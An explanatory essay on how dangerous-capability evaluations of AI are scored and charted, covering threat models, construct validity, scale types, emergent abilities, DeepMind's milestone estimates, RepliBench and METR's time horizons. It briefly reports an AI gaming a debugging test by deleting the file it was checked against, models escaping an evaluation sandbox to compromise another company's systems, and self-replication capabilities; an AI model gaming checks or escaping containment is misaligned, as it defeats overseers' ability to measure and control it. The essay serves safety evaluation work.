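# Choosing the y-axis for dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

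## What dangerous-capability evaluations measure and why the scale matters

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do things that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network, helping someone make a biological weapon, or automating the research that leads to more capable AI systems. AI developers, government institutes and independent organisations run these tests and use the results to decide whether to release a model, who may use it and how tightly to guard it. Charts of the results usually show time on the horizontal axis. The y-axis is the quantity, with its unit, on the vertical axis, such as the percentage of tasks completed or hours of skilled human work. The choice of y-axis matters because progress across the same models can seem to level off on one and speed up on another.

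*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, separates these evaluations from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Musheno considers a capability dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm, so an impressive skill may not qualify. A model that explains uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges, so it brings a lone amateur hardly any closer to a bomb, though it might help a state that already has the engineers and facilities.

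### From a threat model to a score

Evaluators can't directly observe whether a model could enable a catastrophe. In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, an organisation that tests AI models), described how evaluators work back from that question to something they can run. They start with a threat model, which is a description of how a particular harm could come about and what the AI system would have to do in it. They then derive activities from the threat model, tasks from the activities, and a score from the tasks. Each of these steps can leave something out.

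To replicate autonomously, a model would have to obtain computers and run copies of itself outside anyone's control. Barnes mentions that this could include finding criminal groups that will sell it server time while a government tries to prevent the sale. An evaluator who misjudges what the model would have to do will measure a skill that was never the obstacle. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, advise looking for capabilities that remove a bottleneck for the attacker, cover the hardest part of the work, or let the attacker operate at much larger scale. Which capabilities do this depends on the attacker. The paper's running example is a software developer who works at a critical-infrastructure site and turns against it. That person can already program and knows the site, so testing either skill adds little, but the ability to move between machines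 inside the network without detection matters a great deal.

The next link is from the activity to a proxy task, which stands in for the harmful activity and which an evaluator can run safely and repeatedly. Evaluators cannot let a model commit real crimes to test its abilities, and any single task leaves out some properties of the real situation. Gekker and colleagues illustrate the problem with a test of whether a model can discover flaws in software. If the flaw was in the training data, the model may recite the solution. If it was not, the model may find a description of it online, and the test then measures the use of known flaws. Cutting off internet access prevents this but makes the test unlike a real attack, since real attackers have the internet. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment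 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Musheno concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce the settings that matter, and should not try to.

Cost also makes evaluations less realistic. Barnes thinks the most realistic test would be a task that takes several weeks and perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of computing. Results from only a handful of such tasks would depend too much on luck, so evaluators use larger numbers of shorter tasks, and ideally something cheaper still, such as a set of questions on whether the model can recognise the correct next step. The short version may leave out whatever made the long task hard, such as noticing that a plan has failed and starting again. The tasks that people can build and label quickly also tend to be the ones that models find easy, so models pass the test before they can do the real work. Barnes blames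 this selection effect for much of the poor record of academic benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks).

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as success and how much each task contributes to the score. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task scored on whether the output matched the contents of a file. The AI system deleted the file, output an empty string, and got a nearly perfect score. Barnes gives an example of the opposite error. A research engineer from Anthropic attempted one of METR's tasks, spent the whole time on an ambitious approach that failed, and scored zero.

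Every dangerous-capability evaluation involves some level of elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that the evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. A score therefore depends on both the model and the evaluator's effort, and more effort can raise it considerably.

### Construct validity

This chain is supposed to preserve what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes the idea from Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 work on psychological tests. Like intelligence, "mathematical ability" and "cyber capability" can't be measured directly, so the case for a test of either has to rest on indirect evidence.

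*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the kinds of evidence that support a test's validity. Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover the whole capability or only the part that was easy to test. Criterion validity concerns whether the score tracks some outside measure of the capability. A good test should also correlate with tests of related things (convergent evidence) but not with tests of unrelated things (discriminant evidence).

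Dangerous-capability evaluations have trouble on each count. Gekker and colleagues point out that several evaluators have used challenges from capture-the-flag competitions, student-friendly hacking contests in which teams search for a hidden piece of text. Some challenges in one popular contest test general computer science and have little to do with security, so a model could gain points without becoming more dangerous. Criterion validity is harder still to establish, because the natural outside measure would be actual harm, which everyone hopes not to observe. Evidence from people does not carry over to models either. Barnes notes that medical and legal exams predict a human professional's ability much better than a model's, since models have a different profile of strengths.

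Discriminant evidence may be the most worrying. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites earlier work in which model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. Barnes raised the same possibility about METR's own field. She wanted someone to check whether tasks written for one threat model measure anything specific, or mostly test whether the model can "put one foot in front of the other". If they mostly test that general ability, charts labelled "cyber" and "biology" could show the same underlying trend.

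Many test designers do not justify the validity of their tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that, in this review, more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the concept being tested or did not define it, and slightly under half reported no justification or evidence of construct validity. The review covered language-model benchmarks in general, and evaluators who start from a threat model at least begin with a definition. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that safety scores also rest on chains of proxies that their designers assumed to be valid and did not justify.

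### What the numbers permit

Even if a test is valid, in the sense that better models score higher, it is still unclear what one may do with the scores. The standard vocabulary for this question comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) classified scales by the changes that can be made to their numbers without altering what the numbers mean.

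An ordinal scale only ranks things. On the hardness scale for minerals, for example, a higher number means a harder mineral, but the numbers don't show how much harder. Replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 10, 11 would lose no information, because the order stays the same.

An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C, and the two rises are also equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, which is not double.

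A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. Length, weight and duration are measured on ratio scales. Four hours is four times as long as one hour, whether measured in minutes or seconds.

Sources differ on what type of scale a score like "70% of tasks completed" uses. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a table based on Stevens's later work, lists raw test scores as ordinal. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* notes that a benchmark score is already a ratio scale, since 20% is double 10%. They can both be right. The score has a true zero and equal steps as a count of completed tasks, but it may have neither as a measure of capability, because the tenth task may take a different amount of extra capability than the second.

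Stevens granted that breaking his own rules by averaging ordinal numbers often leads to useful results, but he said the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Some statisticians reject his scheme more broadly, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. Charts of AI progress can be judged without settling that dispute, by checking whether a conclusion would hold under a different but equally reasonable way of assigning the numbers.

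A floor effect occurs when a test has no tasks easy enough for weak models, so models of quite different ability all score zero. A ceiling effect occurs when no tasks are hard enough to separate strong models. A test is saturated when systems score so near its maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. Gains must shrink as scores approach 100%, however fast the models are improving, so a flattening curve near the top is very poor evidence that progress has slowed.

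### Ranking, deciding and forecasting

People use capability scores to rank models, decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and forecast when a future model will reach it. Each use requires a scale with different properties.

Imagine three models released at equal intervals. Model A completes every task that takes a skilled person up to 15 minutes and fails all longer tasks. Model B's limit is 1 hour and model C's is 4 hours. Two evaluators each build a suite of ten tasks. Suite 1 has four tasks of up to 15 minutes, five between 15 minutes and 1 hour, and one between 1 and 4 hours. Suite 2 has one, two and seven tasks in the same ranges.

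| Model | Longest task completed | Score on suite 1 | Score on suite 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 minutes | 40% | 10% |
| B | 1 hour | 90% | 30% |
| C | 4 hours | 100% | 100% |

The same models gain 50 points and then 10 on suite 1, where progress seems to be slowing, and 20 points and then 70 on suite 2, where it seems to be accelerating. The difference comes entirely from where the evaluators happened to put their tasks. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Vaintrob similarly describes real benchmarks as projections that stretch some regions of capability and compress others, depending on which tasks the designer included.

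Both suites rank C above B and B above A, and so would any other suite with tasks in all three ranges. Ranking needs only this order, but even that can fail with real models, which don't have such clear limits. Perrier (2025) notes in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that when one system is better at some tasks and worse at others, there may be no single order for a scale to capture.

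Deciding whether to act on a model also requires a capability threshold, which is the level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Say the threat model implies that danger begins when a model can complete hour-long tasks, so that B is the first model to require action. An evaluator who picks a round number and acts at 50% will stop B on suite 1 but not on suite 2. The evaluator can fix this by working out what score corresponds to the dangerous level on each suite, which here is 90% on suite 1 and 30% on suite 2. With these cutoffs, both suites classify all three models correctly. The scale doesn't need equal steps for this decision, only a cutoff in the right place.

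The link back to the threat model matters most when setting the calibrated point. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be convenient to measure, to correspond strongly to the threat model, and to be clear enough that experts looking at the results will agree on whether the model has crossed it. For the disgruntled developer threat model, they suggest setting the threshold at a model whose code moves through the network and causes damage 10% of the time. The suite also needs tasks near the threshold. If the threshold were at 2 hours, suite 2 would have seven tasks near it, but suite 1 would have only one, and the verdict would depend on that task.

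Forecasting requires the most from a scale. On the day of B's release, someone might want to predict when a model will complete every 4-hour task, which means scoring 100% on either suite. On suite 1, the score rose 50 points in the last interval and 10 remain, so a straight line predicts a fifth of an interval. On suite 2, the score rose 20 points and 70 remain, so a straight line predicts three and a half intervals. The correct answer is one interval. The arithmetic is right in both cases, but the forecasts are wrong because a point does not represent a fixed amount of anything.

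Task length does have a defined unit. It grew fourfold from A to B, and another fourfold increase leads to 4 hours, so the forecast is exactly one interval. Getting this right also required some reason to expect growth by a constant factor rather than a constant amount. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the minutes, adding 45 per interval with 180 to go, would have predicted four intervals. With a defined unit, a claim about growth means the same thing at the bottom of the chart as at the top, so the next model's result can show whether the claim was wrong.

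Barnes called the lack of such a scale the bottleneck. For each dangerous capability, she wanted "a smooth y-axis" that extends to the level of concern and on which "the increments need to mean the same thing". Evaluators could then plot models against time, training compute or elicitation effort and see how far they were from that level. She suggested sampling tasks from a natural distribution, reweighting a mixed collection until it resembles one, or building families of tasks in which each task has the same relation to its subtasks. For the unit, she proposed the time a task takes a human, or the cost of paying a human to do it, an idea that METR later developed into its time horizon. Vaintrob is more comfortable with such measures because they estimate a real-world quantity, while the essay on the missing y-axis says that no available scale has steps that are equal in capability itself.

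## Pass-or-fail scores and partial credit in Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluations

Evaluators usually record a long task as passed or failed, which makes the smooth y-axis Barnes wanted hard to get even for a single task. Suppose an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools over many turns) must get all 10 steps of a task right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The agent then completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

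| Success rate per step (p) | Chance of completing all 10 steps | Average steps completed before a failure ends the run | Chance that ten runs all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 2.3 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 3.6 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 5.9 | 1.4% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 7.6 | 0.01% |

If a task has ten independent steps and an agent completes each with probability p, raising p from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 8 percentage points to the completion rate, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24. Equal gains per step therefore look like acceleration. With small samples, pass-or-fail scores can also hide differences between agents. An evaluator who runs the agent ten times at p = 0.7 will usually see no successes, and would record the same zero for an agent that can't complete the first step. Counting completed steps would quickly distinguish the two. Real steps are not independent, since an agent can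 correct an error or build on it for the rest of the run, but the pattern is similar whenever success requires many things to go right.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic is behind a dispute about whether AI capabilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If dangerous capabilities emerge like this, tests of today's models give little warning about the next ones.

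In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the metric. A language model writes its answers in tokens, or short pieces of text. If an arithmetic test accepts only a perfect answer, every token has to be right, so accuracy on an answer of L tokens is roughly p to the power L, where p is now the chance of getting one token right. When p rises steadily with model size, accuracy on long answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply. An alternative metric, token edit distance, counts the tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. It is roughly L × (1 − p), so it falls in proportion to the error rate per token.

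"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four models from the GPT-3 family, ranging in size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing accuracy, the ability seemed to appear abruptly in larger models when the answer was four or five digits long. When the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size. Tests with more questions also showed that even the smallest model did better than chance, and that its apparent score of zero had come from too small a sample.

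Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed signs of emergence. Over 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent by hand appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the model rates the correct option as most likely. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which takes account of how much probability the model gave to the correct option. The researchers also created jumps on purpose by taking image classifiers that improved gradually and giving credit only when a classifier got every image in a set right.

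This is good evidence that a metric can create a jump, but it doesn't show that every jump comes from a metric. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities may really appear abruptly. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. For example, training runs that differ only in their random seed can split into two distinct groups. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think Schaeffer and colleagues' work fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

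A model can improve steadily while its completion rate stays near zero, so that rate is a poor early warning of dangerous capabilities. But even if a partial-credit score rises smoothly, the danger may not, because an attacker who gets nine steps out of ten right may achieve nothing. In that case, the completion rate is what matters. Evaluators who measure partial progress still have to work out what it implies about completing the whole task.

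### DeepMind's milestones

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion, hacking exercises, reasoning about their own situation, and self-proliferation. In the threat model for self-proliferation, an AI system maintains its own infrastructure and acquires enough resources to keep many copies of itself running.

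Mary Phuong (2024) described some of the tasks in her talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*. For example, agents had to set up an email account or a Bitcoin address, build a product that people would pay for, or edit a podcast so that a celebrity seemed to ask for donations. She called the link between the tasks and the threat models very rough, and said the tasks were well below the level at which DeepMind would consider radical action justified. She also wanted an estimate of how long it would be before a model that failed an evaluation would pass it, which ordinary benchmarks didn't provide.

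The simplest estimate of an agent's success rate is the share of complete runs that succeed. If no run succeeds, this gives zero, so Phuong and colleagues turned to milestones, which are subtasks that mark progress through the task. For setting up a Bitcoin wallet, the milestones were downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. The evaluator starts the agent at each milestone as though it had already completed the earlier ones, using a solution written by a person, and runs it several times from there. Multiplying the success rates gives an estimate for the whole task:

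P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × … × P(milestone n, given n − 1)

An agent with a 10% chance at each of four milestones has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the task. It would take about 10,000 runs of the whole task to see one success, but ten runs from each milestone would produce about one success at each. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) showed that using milestones makes the estimate of the agent's chance of completing the task less noisy. With 100 runs per milestone in this example, the estimate's variance is more than 200 times smaller than with 100 complete runs.

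One of the tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unassisted runs at every milestone. To estimate an upper bound on the success rate, Phuong and colleagues started by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at each milestone, then updated on the failures. They concluded with 97.5% probability that the success rate for a complete run was below 1 in 2,700.

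That figure is so low mostly because the task was divided into milestones. If the same forty failures had been complete runs of an undivided task, the same calculation would have given an upper bound of about 1 in 12. The much lower figure is justified only if the agent must pass all four milestones in order, and if its performance from the prepared starting points is a good guide to how it would perform if it had to reach them by itself.

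The bound also covers only one complete run, while a real-world agent could keep trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how many attempts an agent with the same record could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as an attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the limit is 185 attempts at 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed, the limit is only 10. These figures use a different statistical method, so they don't correct the original bound, but they show that the same forty failures provide much less reassurance if the agent can save its progress.

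### Counting expert help in bits

When an agent failed at a milestone, Phuong and colleagues measured how much human help it needed to get through. They called this method expert best-of-N. At each step the model generates N possible next actions, and the evaluator sorts them from the most to the least probable according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. If the expert picks the action in position i, the help costs

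log₂(i × (i + 1)) bits

A bit is a unit of information that corresponds to halving a probability. The first action on the list takes 1 bit, the second 2.6 and the third 3.6. The formula comes from assuming that the right action is in position i with probability 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities, 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, add up to 1 over an infinite list.

Suppose an agent needs four steps and the expert picks the first, third, first and second actions. The help amounts to 1 + 3.6 + 1 + 2.6 bits, or about 8.2 in total. Converting the bits back to probabilities and multiplying them gives an estimated unaided success rate of 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/288.

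If even this failed, the evaluators looked at the probability that the model assigned to a solution written by a person. Phuong hoped that combining the methods would give a fairly continuous measure, in bits of assistance, that DeepMind could plot over time to predict when a model would pass. The reasoning is sound in principle, since logarithms turn products into sums. For the 10-step task above, the completion rate in bits would fall from 5.1 at p = 0.7 to 3.2 at 0.8 and 1.5 at 0.9, which is much closer to a straight line than the raw completion rate. In practice, the method's success depended on how accurate the estimates were.

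### Testing the estimates against measured solve rates

Højmark and colleagues checked this on ten tasks that models could already complete some of the time. The tasks included debugging a program, following puzzles through a series of folders, and calculating how long a marathon runner would take to cover the distance to the Moon. Each step depended on the one before, which should have suited the milestone method. They ran GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, both OpenAI models, 100 times on each complete task and on each milestone. They started each milestone after the first from the model's own successful attempts at the previous one instead of from a human solution. For expert best-of-N, they used three runs per task, with 16 possible actions at each step.

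The results for five of the ten tasks, where success means a correct final answer, were:

| Task | Measured solve rate | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double then double | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Debugging program | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Agent script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The milestone estimates were too low on all ten tasks, by 14 percentage points on average. On seven of them, the measured rate was outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. When Højmark and colleagues counted a complete run as successful only if the agent had also submitted the right value at every milestone, in order, nine of the ten measured rates were inside the interval. So the multiplication worked reasonably well, but the estimates were too low because agents also reached the right answer in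 ways the milestones did not allow for. Someone debugging a large program, for example, can often fix the errors in several orders.

Expert best-of-N did far worse. "Double then double" asks the agent to submit the number 1, then keep doubling it and submitting the result, through eight milestones. GPT-3.5-turbo succeeded 96% of the time. But the method counts at least 1 bit for every choice by the expert, even when the model's first suggestion is almost certain to be right. Eight choices at 1 bit each give an estimated success rate of 1/256, or 0.4%, which matches the table. The method also ranked two tasks in the wrong order, giving "Agent script" a higher estimate of 0.8% even though the same model completed it only 3% of the time.

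A better conversion formula can't fix this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end. Each step slightly raises the number of bits of help recorded but barely changes the solve rate. With enough added steps, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one but a different solve rate, and no formula can convert the same number of bits into both rates. Bits might still be useful for comparing models that take about the same number of steps on the same task, but this experiment didn't test that.

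The milestone bias may be a different size on the tasks DeepMind cared about. The measured solve rates ranged from 3% to 96%, whereas Phuong and colleagues wanted to estimate chances of one in thousands. A human-written starting point could also raise the estimate if it is better than anything the agent would have produced. Still, leaving out alternative routes can only lower the estimate, and open-ended tasks probably have more of these routes than the ten tasks in the experiment. An evaluator who relied on the estimates to show that a model was safe would tend to underestimate the danger.

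### Graded scores after 2024

DeepMind still favoured partial credit in 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out the company's plans for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, recommends that evaluations capture gradual improvement instead of just a pass or fail, and gives the 2024 milestones as its example. It also notes that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so they need to know when a model is approaching a capability threshold.

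This use of milestones is easier to defend than the 2024 estimates. An evaluator can report how many milestones an agent passed without multiplying probabilities, much as later cybersecurity evaluators counted the steps agents completed in simulated attacks. The count shows progress while complete successes are still rare, but it doesn't give the probability of completing the task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took a similar approach to self-replication. Its benchmark RepliBench has 20 evaluations of skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025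 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Gemini 1.0's failures on DeepMind's tasks are therefore very weak evidence about the models that came after it.

The title of *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025) sounds like a much stronger claim. The paper covers thirty models from eight families, which acted on a computer's operating system through the command line. RepliBench also tests whether a model can obtain money and computing power, so a model could succeed at self-replication in one sense and fail in the other.

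The 60% in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report is an average over separate tasks, and the chance of completing the whole process could be much lower. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time at each of four stages would complete all four 13% of the time. An agent with rates of 90%, 90%, 50% and 10% has the same average but would complete all four only 4% of the time. AISI's results look more like the uneven case. The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep access to them. AISI adds that its tasks are simplified, and that a real system would have to carry out the whole sequence without anyone noticing. But multiplying the stages' success rates could understate the risk, for the reason Højmark and colleagues found. A model that steals access to a server doesn't need to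 pass the identity checks or pay for the server.

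## METR's time horizon

Counting milestones shows progress within one task, but a milestone in editing a podcast has no fixed relation to one in setting up a Bitcoin wallet, so counts from different tasks don't belong on the same axis. METR wanted an axis that would work for all of them. In August 2024 it published *An update on our general capability evaluations*, which described a broader kind of test than the "red line" evaluations then in use. A red line evaluation tests whether a model can do one specific dangerous thing, such as copying itself onto a rented server. The newsletter Towards AI reported that METR focused on general autonomous capability instead of relying only on such threat-specific tests, and added about 50 tasks in cybersecurity, software and similar areas. PulseAugur's summary of the post, *METR evaluates AI autonomy*, describes the aim as a continuous measure of autonomy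 that would serve as a proxy for a model's potential effect on the world and help people forecast.

A red line test is close to the actual decision someone has to make, but like DeepMind's pass-or-fail tasks, it gives little warning before a model first succeeds. A continuous measure also gives readings for weak models, so it can show a trend, but it is less directly tied to any particular harm.

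David Rein, one of the METR researchers who developed the measure, has said he wanted a single axis for every model from GPT-2 onward. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could barely write a coherent paragraph. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that nobody had built a test with questions easy enough to measure GPT-2 and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025 that could write complex programs in one go. To solve this, METR combined three sets of tasks and placed them all on one scale of human working time, the unit Barnes had proposed.

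### How METR computes a horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR posts its measurements and describes the procedure on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR used a suite of 228 tasks for most of 2026. Of these, 66 (a set called SWAA) are single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, many of them much longer. The other 5 are the research-engineering problems of RE-Bench, on which most human experts can make some progress in eight hours. Every task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

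METR then hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the original paper, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), and the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no successful human time for a task, a researcher estimates one.

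METR next puts the model in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its turns, and adjusts the set-up on a small separate group of tasks. It then runs the resulting agent on each task in the suite, usually six or eight times, and scores each run as a pass or a fail.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's predicted chance of success is

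p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses h and β for each model to make the observed passes and failures as likely as possible. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Tasks from the same family resemble each other, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen similar tasks then has the same total weight as four unrelated ones.

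Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Take a model with h = 293 minutes and, for illustration, β = 0.7. At p = 0.8 the bracket is 1/4, and 1/4 to the power 1/0.7 is about 0.138. The 80% horizon is therefore 293 × 0.138, or about 40 minutes. A model that completes five-hour tasks about half the time is 80% reliable only on tasks of up to 40 minutes. Other slopes give very different answers for the same 50% horizon:

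| Success rate | Horizon if β = 0.5 | Horizon if β = 0.7 | Horizon if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78 hours | 35 hours | 20 hours |
| 50% | 293 minutes | 293 minutes | 293 minutes |
| 80% | 18 minutes | 40 minutes | 73 minutes |
| 99% | 2 seconds | 25 seconds | 3 minutes |

A 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length is an average, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon it put at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the one task an attacker needs is in the first group, the model is far more dangerous than a 50% chance suggests.

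### The results, from seconds to a working week

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. GPT-2's 50% horizon was 2 seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about 50 minutes. Over the six years between those models, the horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months. METR also tried straight-line and hyperbolic fits, but a constant doubling time matched the data much better than either.

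In January 2026 METR replaced its suite with a larger one, METR's Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR remeasured 14 of its 33 models. The estimates for some of them, in minutes, were:

| Model | First suite (TH1) | Time Horizon 1.1, as first published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
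| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

On the second suite, time-horizon estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones, which makes the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the first suite to 131 on the second. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but that comparison reuses the old figures for the earliest models. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the second suite measures a slightly different quantity. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time more than changing suites does, from 131 days to 89 on the second suite.

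All of these numbers predate 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. The mistake penalised large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. In a later post on its modelling assumptions, METR explains that the mistake raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14 and a half hours to 11 hours 59 minutes.

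Even the corrected figure is very uncertain, and Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples task families, tasks and runs at random and refits the curve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability.

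In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon results. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used. Because the estimate is only a lower bound, it can't show whether the trend continued, sped up or slowed.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the earlier suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about one working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

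The doubling time strongly affects how soon models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. METR's 2025 paper extrapolated its trend to that point in about 2030. From a horizon of one 40-hour week, reaching 167 hours takes only about two doublings. That is about seven months at the faster rate and fourteen at the original one, and both dates come well before 2030.

### Which tasks go into the suite

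METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty in its results. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR refitted the curves on the private tasks alone, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that gap comes from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one RE-Bench task where Opus 4.5 never had, and on three others the success rate rose from 25% or 50% to at least 86%. METR's simple checks found no sign that these gains came from memorised answers, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter. That seems right, but it is still a concern, because a handful of problems accounted for nearly five hours of the horizon.

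Outside software the differences are larger still. In follow-up work, METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models are bad at interpreting images. In a list of the measure's limitations published by METR, one of the original paper's main authors put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. In some sets of tasks, length hardly predicts success. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and whether a model could do it, and the same METR author says he still doesn't know why.

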